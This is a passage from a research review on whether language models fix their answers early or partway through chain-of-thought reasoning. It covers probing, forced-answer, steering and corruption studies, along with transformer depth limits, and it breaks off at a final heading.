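
### Larger models have the answer sooner

In the same analysis of four models distilled from R1, the best probe's average accuracy on MMLU rose with model size, from 55.4% at 1.5 billion parameters to 64.5% at 7 billion, 71.8% at 14 billion and 73.4% at 32 billion. It was 88.0% for R1 itself. With the smallest model, the probe began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. Boppana and colleagues explain the trend by saying that a larger model is more likely to have memorised the relevant fact, while a smaller one has to use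 its chain to reach an answer.

That is plausible, but the models differ in more than size. The distilled ones are Qwen2.5 models with further training, while R1 has a different architecture. For the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, probes at many layers failed to learn the task at all, perhaps because training was unstable, so the best layer's result may understate what the states contain. There is also no matching result for hard questions, because the researchers left out GPQA after finding that the smaller models' answers were concentrated on a few options.

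### Does "wait" mean that something has changed?

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider". They seem to do so less when the answer was never in doubt, so these phrases are some evidence of the model's uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every step at which R1 backtracked, had a sudden realisation or questioned its earlier reasoning, and called these steps inflections. They counted a chain as high-confidence if the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout, as it did in 215 of R1's 522 chains on MMLU. R1 averaged 0.020 inflections per step in these chains and 0.045 in the rest. For GPT-OSS the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

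Inflections are about twice as common when the probe is less sure, but they still occur in about two of every 100 steps in R1's high-confidence chains. Question difficulty could also produce this result, even if no particular "wait" is linked to a particular change inside the model, because hard questions would both lower the probe's confidence and make the model reconsider more.

To look for such a link, the researchers checked whether inflections tended to occur within ten steps of a large shift in the probe, defined as a change of 20 percentage points in the probability of its leading answer from one step to the next. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider after a shift as in stretches without one, but on GPQA there was no clear effect. GPT-OSS reconsidered after 59% of shifts on MMLU, compared with 35% for stretches without a shift, but on GPQA it reconsidered less often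 after shifts than in stretches without one. Different window lengths and thresholds changed the results substantially. An inflection is therefore some evidence that the model was unsure about the question, but a poor guide to when its answer changed.

### An answer that settles in one sentence

The probe's jump at step 38 of the Python chain may or may not be typical. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used forced answering to look for such jumps in three reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B). They tested the models on GPQA-Diamond and on three sets of problems without answer options: MATH-500 and AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles).

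They forced an answer after every sentence and recorded it along with its probability. Let p₀ be the model's confidence with no chain, pᵢ its confidence after sentence i, and pₙ its confidence after the full chain. The commitment boundary i* is the sentence with the largest single increase:

Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁,  i* = the i for which Δᵢ is largest

For the egg problem, the confidences might be 0.10 with no chain, then 0.15, 0.20, 0.92 and 0.94 after successive sentences. The increases are 0.05, 0.05, 0.72 and 0.02, and the boundary is at the third sentence, "9 × 2 = 18."

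Since pᵢ is the probability of only the first token of an answer, 18 and 180 could be confused if the model splits 180 into 18 and 0. Scalena and colleagues discard chains with such collisions, about 9% on average. They also compare the full answers, calling a confident answer a "final guess" if it matches the final one and a "mid-guess" if it doesn't. An answer is confident if pᵢ is above the halfway point between p₀ and pₙ.

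Every chain has a largest increase in confidence, so the evidence for a real boundary is the size of that increase. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest increase was a median of 4.6 times the second largest across 3,119 chains, and most confidence values were near either the starting level or the final one. Across all the models and datasets, confidence stayed above the halfway point after the boundary.

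Depending on the dataset, the boundary came after 13 to 23% of the tokens in Gemma's chains and after 43 to 68% in gpt-oss-20b's. Many chains passed through mid-guesses before the boundary. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b chains with at least one mid-guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. Separate chains for the same problem tended to share mid-guesses, as we would expect if these were real candidate answers and not noise from the interruption.

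In one respect, the boundary is a weaker finding than an early probe reading. It marks when the model could first give its final answer with confidence, but not whether the text already contained that answer. In the egg example, the boundary sentence states the answer, 18. A chain can include a long stretch of checking after its boundary even if the model never had the answer before the text stated it.

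### Damaging the chain before and after the boundary

If the answer settles at the boundary, errors before it should do more harm than errors after it. Scalena and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-20b on AIME problems by shifting a random share of the numbers up or down by 1 to 5. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and altered numbers there. In the other, they kept the whole chain and altered only numbers after the boundary. In both conditions, they then forced the model to answer.

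| Answers unchanged after the damage | Numbers before the boundary | Numbers after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of numbers altered | 61% | 95% |
| 50% of numbers altered | 27% | 72% |

The unaltered text up to the boundary always gave the original answer, so that part of the chain was sufficient. The text after the boundary clearly matters less than the text before it, and the researchers call this later reasoning "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

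The word is too strong for the second row. Damage after the boundary changed 28% of the answers when half the numbers were wrong, so the model did not ignore that text. The two conditions are also unequal, because the model could still see an intact solution when the damage came after the boundary, but nothing intact when it came before. Restoring the rest of the chain after early damage would show whether later checking can repair an error.

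After the boundary, the models kept writing as though the answer were still open, starting sentences with words such as "wait" and "but" about as often as before. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that inflections are rarer in high-confidence chains, because the two studies measured different things. Boppana and colleagues compared whole chains with each other, while Scalena and colleagues compared two parts of the same chain and counted opening words without judging whether the model changed course. A model could well adopt a hesitant style for a difficult question and continue in it after the answer has settled.

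### Can a probe find the boundary on new tasks?

Forced answering after every sentence takes a lot of compute, so Scalena and colleagues trained attention probes to classify a chain's current stage as no guess, mid-guess or final guess. The probes do not predict the answer itself, so they also work on problems without a fixed list of options. The training data came only from MATH-500. A probe "fired" when it predicted a final guess for two sentences in a row.

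On MATH-500 questions not used in training, the gpt-oss-20b probe fired at or after the boundary in 92% of chains and too early in 6%. On the three other datasets, it fired at or after the boundary in 69 to 97% of chains and too early in 3 to 20%. The Qwen3-14B probe fired at or after the boundary in 98% of chains on MATH-500 and 78 to 98% on the other datasets. Gemma's results are puzzling because its probe did so in only 62% of chains on MATH-500, which supplied the training examples, but in 98 to 99% on the other datasets.

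These success rates appear to include chains in which the probe fired long after the boundary, because in the tests of different probe settings, the shares of early, successful and missed detections add up to about 100%, with no separate category for late ones. The gpt-oss-20b probe found the exact sentence in only 27% of MATH-500 chains, with a median delay of 9% of the chain. For Gemma, the median delay was 25 to 36% on the new datasets. The probes are fairly good at detecting that an answer has settled, even on unfamiliar tasks, but much worse at locating when it did. Both research groups could still save tokens by using them to end chains early.

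### From the start, or partway through?

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, partly because they describe different chains. Scalena and colleagues dropped every chain whose question the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and every chain in which confidence in the correct answer rose by less than 0.5. These filters would normally exclude a case like "New World Order", where the answer is available from the start. Boppana and colleagues kept such cases, which seem to be common on MMLU.

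Averaging can also hide sudden changes. If 70 of 100 chains have the final answer from the start and the other 30 each jump to it at a random point, the average accuracy will climb smoothly from about 70% to 100%, although no single chain changes gradually. The slow rise on GPQA could likewise come from chains that change abruptly at different points.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare tasks more directly in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. On four kinds of task, they forced an answer before the first sentence of the chain and after every sentence, then counted the questions on which the answer never changed.

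| Questions on which the forced answer never changed | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool from a list | 97.7% | 87.3% |
| Four-option exam questions | 58.6% | 56.1% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 74.7% |
| Competition mathematics, numeric answer | 19.4% | 9.9% |

When a model is choosing a tool, the answer is therefore usually present from the start. The same is true of some exam questions but not others, and in competition mathematics the answer usually appears partway through the chain of thought.

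The most likely answer can change many times before a confident one appears. With GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort, a setting Scalena and colleagues also used, Datta and colleagues found that the forced answer to a mathematics problem changed nearly 14 times per chain. When they counted only answers that lasted for several sentences, fewer than three changes remained. Many of the brief changes were probably to low-confidence answers, which the definition of a mid-guess would exclude. A single boundary is still a fair description of when a confident answer appears.

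Other measurements also put the boundary near the middle. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), between 41 and 52% of the tokens came after the trial answer first matched the final one, across five reasoning models. But the trial answer can still change after that first match. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports that once a model first reaches a correct answer, the chance that it is still correct falls to around 0.2 after roughly 100 further steps. Some of those first correct answers must be lucky guesses, and chains that run for another 100 steps are likely to be on difficult problems, so the figure does not describe a typical chain. It does show that a model can give the right answer before it has settled on it.

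Accuracy on arithmetic can follow a pattern that neither account predicts. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested versions of Olmo-3-7B on sums of four- and six-digit numbers. The models were often right when forced to answer before any reasoning, but their accuracy fell sharply after the first few steps and recovered only near the end. Halfway through, at most 18.8% of the chains in any condition had reached a correct answer that stayed correct at every later test. A half-finished sum fills the text with partial results, and the model may give one of those when interrupted, so Dalton does not conclude that the model loses the answer.

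Researchers also disagree about whether the task or the model matters more. Boppana and colleagues emphasise task difficulty, while Scalena and colleagues find that the boundary's position depends mainly on the model family. But excluding questions that the model can answer without a chain of thought removes many of the easy ones, which makes any effect of difficulty harder to see.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that the task matters more than the model. They applied the model's own output layer to its intermediate hidden states (the logit lens) to see when the correct answer became likely, and checked whether the text had stated it by then. Over nine models and seven benchmarks, the hidden states and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps, and differences between benchmarks were larger than differences between models. But on MMLU-Pro, a harder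 version of MMLU, agreement ranged from 12.8% for one model to 91.6% for another, a spread that averages over benchmarks hide. The combination of model and task therefore probably matters more than either alone.

### What the four options contribute

Most of the evidence for very early answers comes from multiple-choice questions. This format makes early answers easier to find. The probe chooses from a short, fixed list, so it is more likely to match the model's final answer by chance. The correct answer is also in the prompt, so the model only has to select it.

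We can estimate the effect of accidental agreement on the results of Datta and colleagues. Suppose that a model with no idea of the answer sticks to one guess, and that a quarter of the time this turns out to be its final choice. If k is the share of questions on which Qwen3-4B really has its answer from the start, then

k + (1 − k) / 4 = 0.586, which gives k ≈ 0.45

That is still more than twice the 19.4% for mathematics, so luck alone does not explain the difference. But the exam questions and the mathematics problems differ in content as well as format, so this comparison cannot show how much each contributes.

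Multiple-choice options also give a model information it can use. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compares 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without options. Large models that could reason after seeing the options scored significantly higher than when they had to produce the answer themselves. A model may be able to rule out three implausible options in its first pass over the question, even if it could not have produced the answer without the options. If so, an early "B" is weaker evidence that the model has finished calculating than an early "18".

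But multiple-choice options are neither sufficient nor necessary for an early answer. GPQA-Diamond questions also have four options, but their answers are much harder to read at the start. Search queries have no options, yet more than half kept essentially the same meaning from the first forced attempt to the last.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, show how much difficulty matters when the format stays the same. They inserted an error into one step of a correct chain, cut the chain there, and let Gemma-2-9B continue. Among 29 MMLU subjects, all with four options, the error led to a wrong final answer in 7.5% of cases for high-school psychology and 53.7% for global facts. On GSM8K, whose word problems have no options but are easy for this model, similar errors did so in 6.5% of cases. The test measures how much the model relies on the written steps, not when its answer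 becomes readable. But questions about global facts require recall rather than long calculations, so whether the model can already answer without the written steps seems to matter more than whether people would answer that kind of question from memory.

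## Is the answer there early when a problem needs several dependent steps?

A model can often answer a recall question while it is still reading the prompt. A calculation is harder to finish early if each step needs the previous result, because the model has to do the steps in order. Transformers, the usual type of language model, have a fixed number of layers in which to do them before writing a token.

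### A limit on work in sequence

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this observation into a theorem by comparing transformers with circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate takes many bits and outputs 1 if at least k of them are 1 (or, for a second kind of gate, at most k). A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of steps that must happen in sequence. TC⁰ is the class of problems these circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input length n grows and their number of gates grows only polynomially (like n² or n³, not 2ⁿ).

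Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one pass if it stores its numbers with roughly log n bits for an input of n tokens. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond anything practical. A longer input therefore lets a transformer do more work in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. The result also implies that, if some problems solvable in polynomial time lie outside TC⁰, no transformer can exactly solve every system of linear equations in a single pass. Complexity theorists widely believe that such problems exist, but had not proved it when the paper appeared.

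The theorem leaves a lot open. It concerns inputs that grow without bound, so it does not stop a model from solving a small problem, such as the one about the eggs, in one pass. Nor does it apply to a model that reads its own output, as happens in a chain of thought. And a problem can look sequential to a person without being sequential for a circuit. An example is Parity, the task of deciding whether a digit occurs an even or an odd number of times in a row of digits. A person would count along the row, but a layer of threshold gates can test all at once whether the digit occurs at least once (T₁), at least twice (T₂), and so on. The sum

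T₁ − T₂ + T₃ − T₄ + …

is 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. For a count of three it is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1. So if a model fails at Parity without a chain, the theorem is not the reason.

### How many steps fit into one pass?

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured what a network learns to compute, as distinct from what it could compute. Their prompts list the connections in a graph where several equally long branches leave a central node, and name the node at the end of one branch. The model must give the first node on that branch. Nothing near the centre distinguishes the branches, so the model has to trace a path several nodes long before it writes anything. The researchers trained each model on a single branch length and showed it only the right answers, not the intermediate steps.

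A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to do this for up to three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after fine-tuning, and GPT-5.4, which the researchers could not fine-tune, reached seven from examples in its prompt. These figures are generous, since a model counted as reaching a depth if its accuracy was detectably above chance. When models could write out the path, they learned to handle twenty steps after only 20 training updates.

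The ceiling seems to come more from learning than from the architecture. Models trained on five steps could handle up to eight, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight never did better than guessing. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned at least 15 steps from a mixture of short and long problems.

Everyday problems don't require dependent steps as strictly as these graphs do, and strong models can solve a fair number of them without a chain. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks with reasoning tokens blocked. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* on Gwern Branwen's website gives its headline result as a 50% success rate on problems that take people three minutes. However, some of the benchmarks call for long outputs or several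 turns, which could carry intermediate results.

Even meaningless text can help. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that when Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition problems immediately, its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% if filler, such as a row of numbers, came before the answer. The filler's content is fixed in advance, so it cannot return a result to the lower layers as a written step can, and the theorem still applies.

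### Reading the chain token by token

Theory therefore permits an early answer on many multi-step problems, and the question becomes whether models have one. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked for early answers on 12 tasks with a probe that they call Tele-Lens. It transforms the hidden state h at one token and one layer, and then applies the model's own output layer L:

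h′ = GeLU(hA)B

p = softmax(h′L)

The matrix A compresses the state from 5,120 numbers, in Qwen3-32B, to 256. The function GeLU then leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero, and B expands the result back to the original size. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only A and B, about 2.6 million numbers per layer, to predict the model's eventual answer. Variants of the probe predict the next eight tokens and the length of the chain.

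Three of the tasks, Parity, Cycle and Subsum, need an explicit procedure. In Cycle, the model is given the connections in a graph made up of either one large loop or two smaller ones, and must say whether a path leads from one given point to another. In Subsum, it must give the last digit of the largest total that can be made from a list of numbers without using two neighbours. Five tasks involve math or logic, including GSM8K, and four rely mostly on knowledge or reading, including MMLU and CommonsenseQA (everyday questions with five options). Xu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write wrong options for the math problems so that every task had a fixed list of answers.

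Xu and colleagues studied Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on the same 12 tasks by reinforcement learning. The smaller model solves 98.3% of Parity problems, and its chains average about 1,300 characters, compared with 10,600 for Qwen3-32B. Because it has practised the tasks and reasons with few detours, they treat it as an upper bound on how far ahead a model might plan.

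### The last four digits

On Parity, the smaller model goes through the row digit by digit. Just after it counts the fourth-last digit, the probe gives the eventual answer an average probability of 0.49, where guessing would give 0.50. The probability is 0.51 after each of the next two digits, then jumps to 0.97 after the last digit and later peaks at 0.99. For Qwen3-32B, the probability rises from 0.51 to 0.94 when the model counts the last digit.

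The earlier states may still be useful despite the flat stretch. In one example, Qwen3-32B counts the sevens in 71270777577717. The running count is 8 after the twelfth and thirteenth digits, and the final 7 changes it from even to odd. In the two examples that Xu and colleagues print, the target digit makes up 44% and 64% of the digits, so each new digit is roughly as likely as not to reverse the answer. Even a state that tracked the count perfectly would therefore predict the final answer little better than chance until the last digit.

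The result is still evidence that the model does not look ahead. The whole row is in the prompt, so after the second-to-last digit the model could combine its count with the last digit, but this probe does not detect it doing so.

Cycle shows the same pattern: the answer becomes readable only once the chain has traced a full path or loop. The length predictions also suggest that the model has no overall plan. Early states predict the chain's length well on Parity and Subsum, where it follows from the length of the input. They predict it poorly on Cycle, where it depends on the distance between the two points, which the model computes only by tracing the path. The smaller model's top five guesses include the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens of the chain, but less often further ahead, except in the formulaic chains for tasks such as Parity.

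### A fainter signal on knowledge questions

On CommonsenseQA and MMLU, by contrast, the probe's accuracy rises within the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues describe this early signal as a vague impression of the answer rather than the product of a plan, mainly because on almost all tasks the best accuracy from these tokens is lower than Qwen3-32B's accuracy when it answers directly. They go on to use the signal to decide when a model can skip its chain of thought.

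That comparison favours the direct answer. A model answering directly can use every layer and draw on every position in the prompt, whereas Tele-Lens receives a single state from a point where the model may only be about to write "Okay". The probe was also trained on few such states. For Qwen3-32B, Xu and colleagues kept a 5% sample of the tokens for training, so only about 11,000 of the 2.4 million training states can have come from the first five tokens of the chains. Boppana and colleagues' results on MMLU also showed that a probe on single states can miss most of what an attention probe finds. A weak signal in one early state is therefore poor evidence that the model has only a vague impression.

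This doubt hardly affects the three procedural tasks, because direct answering fails on them too. Without a chain, Qwen3-32B scores 46.8% on Parity, 45.4% on Cycle and 8.4% on Subsum, where guessing would give 50%, 50% and 10%. If the answer were present in a form the model could use, it should do better than guessing. Xu and colleagues connect these failures with the theoretical limits on transformers. That can't be right for Parity, because a shallow circuit for it exists and the model has just not learned one.

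### Sub-answers that appear one at a time

Even when the final answer can't be read from a model's early states, the model may already have computed some intermediate results, so Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) looked for those too in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. Their hardest problems have this form: A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2, A = ? All values are single digits, and the model writes out each substitution and sum. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable at each layer and token position, using 10,000 problems, and tested the probes on 2,000 others that shared no equations with the first set. The table gives the best accuracy at any layer and position for Qwen2.5-7B.

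| Value | Operations needed | Before the chain | During the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| A | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

While reading the problem, the model seems to get partway through the one sum that it can do immediately, and hardly any further.

Kudo and colleagues repeated the test on two-operation problems with nine models of 3 to 34 billion parameters. Before the chain began, the best probes identified the intermediate value in 29 to 67% of cases and the final answer in 18 to 26%. Five of the nine models had the same final-answer score, 17.8%, probably because their probes had learned only to predict the most common digit. In all nine models, probes could identify the final answer with more than 90% accuracy only in the last equation, where the model was already writing it.

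Some problems included a sum that the answer did not require. Before the chain began, the probes recovered the result of this unnecessary sum about as often as that of a necessary one (43.7% against 47.7%). During the chain, they recovered the necessary result every time and the unnecessary one in at most 23.7% of cases. Kudo and colleagues suggest that the model avoids computing values the answer doesn't require. The results during the chain fit that explanation, but the model seems to start computing both sums while reading the problem.

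The researchers also copied hidden states from one problem to another, one equation and four layers at a time. Copying states from the chain could change the final answer to that of the other problem, while copying states from the problem statement had little effect. But the written steps stayed unchanged, so the model could still read the original intermediate results.

In a test reported in the paper's appendix, Qwen2.5-7B still solved 77.8% of the two-operation problems when the examples in the prompt showed answers with no steps. In that setting, the best probe accuracy for the final answer before the model began its output was 40.8%, compared with 17.9% when the examples showed full chains. So the model may be able to compute an answer without written steps even if that answer is missing from its states before a chain. When the format calls for written steps, the model seems to do much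 of the computation only as it writes them.

### Interrupting after each step

A probe can miss an answer that the model could use, so it is useful to test the model's own answers partway through the chain. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) had two Qwen2.5 models write chains for 200 GSM8K problems and forced them to answer after each step. In a separate test on 100 problems, the model received increasingly long portions of a correct solution it had not written.

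| Correct answers after | Question only | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, own chain | 1.5% | 2% | 14% | 27% | 24% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, own chain | 1.5% | 2% | 8% | 14% | 16% | 49% |
| Correct solution supplied | 2% | 5% | 27% | 53% | 77% | 99% |

After one step, the smaller model could already answer 3.5% of the problems it eventually solved, and the larger model could answer 4.1%. These estimates are quite uncertain because each model solved about 100 problems, and the 95% intervals reach 8.8% for the smaller model and 10.0% for the larger one.

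These percentages cover only the first step. By the third, the smaller model solved about half as many problems as it did with its whole chain. The steep rise for the supplied solutions may also occur partly because the answer can appear in a calculation before the closing line repeats it. The larger model did worse than the smaller one even with a complete chain, so the absolute numbers may partly reflect how the test asked for answers or extracted them. Still, these caveats don't imply that an answer was available at the start, and the questions in this test were not multiple choice.

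Han and colleagues also found that a probe could read the answer only late in the chain on an artificial puzzle. Solving the puzzle takes two reasoning steps, and the prompt presents the candidate answers symmetrically so that surface cues don't reveal the right one. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of the puzzles when it wrote out its reasoning. A probe on single states identified the final answer 17.8% of the time at the end of the prompt and 18.1% halfway through the chain, both at chance level, and 56.9% just before the line with the answer. Using more powerful probes on states from before the chain did not help. The largest, with 6.3 million parameters, fitted 95.9% of its training examples, but no probe got above 19.3% on new ones.

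### Between recall and calculation

The late answers on Parity and Cycle don't contradict the early answers on recall questions. A history question may involve several facts, but the model can look them up in parallel because none depends on another. In Parity and Cycle, at least in the way that models solve them, almost every step depends on the result of an earlier one.

The accuracies that Xu and colleagues report for Qwen3-32B offer a rough way to place other tasks between these extremes. The last column below is the share of the chain's advantage over guessing that the model already has without a chain:

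share = (direct accuracy − chance) / (accuracy with chain − chance)

| Task | Chance | Direct answer | With chain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 77.6% | 82.3% | 92% |
| MMLU | 25% | 78.8% | 91.4% | 81% |
| ZebraLogic, with options | 16.7% | 50.6% | 90.2% | 46% |
| GSM8K, with options | 20% | 49.0% | 97.9% | 37% |
| MATH, with options | 20% | 39.3% | 97.7% | 25% |
| Cycle | 50% | 45.4% | 96.6% | none |
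| Parity | 50% | 46.8% | 80.9% | none |

GPQA falls near the middle, with 42.6% for direct answers and 63.8% with a chain. This fits Boppana and colleagues' finding that answers are much harder to read early on GPQA than on MMLU. A share near the middle can mean that the model can answer some of the questions in one pass, or that it can usually rule out a few options. The measure also describes what the model can do when it has to answer immediately, and the two-operation sums show that this can be considerably more than a probe finds at the start of a chain.

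Logic problems with short proofs are another intermediate case, where the model matters as much as the task. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) put an error into one step of a chain, deleted the later steps, and measured how much the correct answer's lead over the closest alternative shrank. The loss is a percentage of the original lead, so 100% means the lead disappeared and a negative value means it grew. On GSM8K, the average loss was above 96% for both Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. On PrOntoQA, which asks whether a statement follows from a set of rules, it was 84.3% for Llama, 20.6% for DeepSeek and −52.5% for Gemma-2-9B.

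Gemma nevertheless solved 99% of the PrOntoQA problems. It may well reach the conclusion while reading the rules, in which case damaging the chain would have little effect on its accuracy. But the answer is always either true or false, and a model can pick the right one from surface features of the rules without following the proof. Testing direct answers on problems with longer proofs would help distinguish these explanations, since accuracy should eventually fall if the model computes the answer in one pass, but not if it uses a shortcut.

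## Is a readable answer a decision the model has already made?

A probe can sometimes predict a model's final answer long before the model writes it. Han and colleagues accept such early readings, including those of Boppana and colleagues and Scalena and colleagues, but they object to concluding that the model has already decided. To count as a decision, a readable answer must also influence what the model answers and persist through the reasoning that follows.

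### An answer at the end of the prompt

The strongest evidence for an early decision comes from short yes-or-no questions. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small instruction-tuned models with no special training in long reasoning: Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion). The models had to say whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima), whether a statement fits clues about the order of a few objects, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

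Each prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". Cox and colleagues saved the hidden state at the final colon for 500 training questions. They subtracted the mean state before a no answer from the mean state before a yes answer to get a direction w. To score a new question, they computed the cosine similarity between its hidden state and w. They randomized whether A or B meant yes and labeled each state by the answer's meaning instead of its letter, so a model's bias toward one letter could not help the probe.

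The table gives the range over the five models, except in the first column, which gives an average. The last two columns come from tests that replaced the chain of thought.

| Task | Accuracy gained from the chain (points) | Probe AUC | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by a misleading chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.2 | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social Chemistry | −0.2 | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
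| Sports Understanding | 9.4 | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical Deduction | 9.7 | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On most tasks, the final answer is readable before the model has written any reasoning. The probe predicts the model's own answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Qwen 1.5B got 67.2% of the anachronism questions right with a chain of thought, but its probe predicted the model's answers with an AUC of 0.988. A perfect detector of real anachronisms would have had an AUC of about 0.67 at predicting those answers, assuming the model erred equally often in both directions.

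Cox and colleagues attribute the low probe scores on Logical Deduction to the models working out those answers during the chain, since reasoning helps most on this task. That fits the comparison between tasks, but the pattern across models within the task is the opposite. Gemma 9B gained most from its chain (from 65.4% to 89.6%) and had the most readable answers (0.88), while Gemma 2B gained nothing and had the least readable ones (0.69). Gemma 2B was right only 62% of the time, and its output was sampled with some randomness, so many of its answers may have been close to random, which no probe could predict.

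### Pushing the answer the other way

To test whether w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues steered the model by adding αw at every token after the prompt, at the layer where the probe worked best. Positive values of α push toward yes and negative values toward no. On questions the model had answered correctly, they steered toward the wrong answer with strengths from 2 to 20 and counted how many answers flipped.

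Any large push can damage a model's reasoning, so a control test used random pushes of the same length as w but at right angles to it. Steering along w flipped more answers than these random pushes did in every combination of model and task. The difference was largest in Gemma 9B and Qwen 7B, mainly because random pushes had less effect on them.

*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, a conference listing of the same work, reports a flip rate of over 50% in its abstract, where the longer paper reports only that answers flipped "often". On yes-or-no questions, that figure means little without the control, because a model reduced to guessing would also change about half its answers. The flip rate for random directions did level off at about 50% at high strengths. The evidence is that w flipped more answers than random directions did at equal strength. The tests of random directions also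 included questions the model had got wrong, where its answers were probably easier to flip, so the comparison may understate the gap.

This result does not always hold. Dalton ran a similar test on addition with two versions of Olmo-3-7B. At the end of the prompt, a probe was 71 to 74% accurate at predicting whether a given column would receive a carry, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common answer. But steering along the probe's direction had no more effect on the model's answer than steering at right angles to it.

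Cox and colleagues' intervention, however, started after the colon, so it never altered the state that the probe had read. It shows that later states can push the answer toward yes or no, but not that the state at the colon did so in the original run. The intervention also continued through the tokens of the final answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that part of the effect may come from biasing the choice of those tokens, and they suggest stopping the intervention before the answer begins. A preference for the word "yes" would not be enough to change the answer, since the model had to name a letter first and the letters changed places between questions, but a push toward the meaning "yes" could still have an effect while the model was giving its answer.

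### False premises and broken inferences

Steering the model toward a different answer produced two kinds of faulty reasoning. In *confabulation*, the model invents a false premise from which the wrong answer follows. On one sports question, the unsteered model began with a true premise and answered correctly. When steered toward yes, it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and answered yes. In *non-entailment*, the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow from them. Given that a jeep is older than a wagon and a sports car is older than the jeep, Qwen 1.5B correctly worked out that the sports car is older than the wagon, but then accepted the statement that the sports car is the newest.

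Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation is evidence against a general collapse of reasoning, because the model has to pick a falsehood that supports its conclusion. Another objection is that steering changes what the chain says, and the chain then determines the answer. They cite non-entailment against this, because in those cases the written reasoning still pointed to the right answer.

Both arguments have force, but they rely on a minority of the cases. Cox and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini classify the steered chains, and had it judge 200 of them twice. In the first round it labeled 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. Another 108 had both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow even from those premises, and some of these were gibberish. The two rounds agreed on 81.5% of the labels. So many of the flipped answers involve reasoning that has simply broken down,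 especially at high steering strengths.

The two patterns also fit different explanations of how steering changes the answer. We would expect confabulation if steering acted through the text, since a free throw is more plausible once the model has written that Messi plays basketball. Non-entailment requires some influence on the answer that bypasses the text, which could come from an early belief or from steering the answer tokens directly. Neither pattern shows that an early belief lasts through a chain generated without steering.

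### Dots and misleading chains

If the model settled its answer before generating the chain, removing the chain should rarely change the answer. For each model and task, Cox and colleagues took 50 correct responses, replaced the reasoning with three dots and let the model answer. In 18 of the 20 model-task combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed.

That is good evidence that these models can usually reach the same answer without their written reasoning, but not that they had reached it by the colon, because the dots and the words that introduce the answer give them a few more forward passes. On Logical Deduction, the dots changed none of Qwen 3B's 50 answers, although its probe had an AUC of only 0.69. Either the model computed the answer after the colon or it had encoded the answer in a form that this probe could not read. When there are two options, a model that guesses will also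 keep its old answer half the time, so a 20% change rate could mean that the model had the answer on only 60% of the questions and guessed on the rest.

Gemma 9B shows the opposite mismatch on the sports questions. Its probe had an AUC of 0.96, yet the dots changed 52% of its answers, about as many as guessing would. The unfamiliar format probably caused this, because the model answered the same questions directly with 77.8% accuracy when the instructions asked for a bare answer and the worked examples gave one. Even so, the model often failed to give an answer that the probe could read when its reasoning was missing.

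In the other test, GPT-5 made small changes to each chain so that it implied the wrong answer without stating it. The edited chains changed more than half of every model's answers on Anachronisms, although answers on that task were almost perfectly readable and reasoning helped little. The models changed their answers much less often on Social Chemistry.

### Reasoning models

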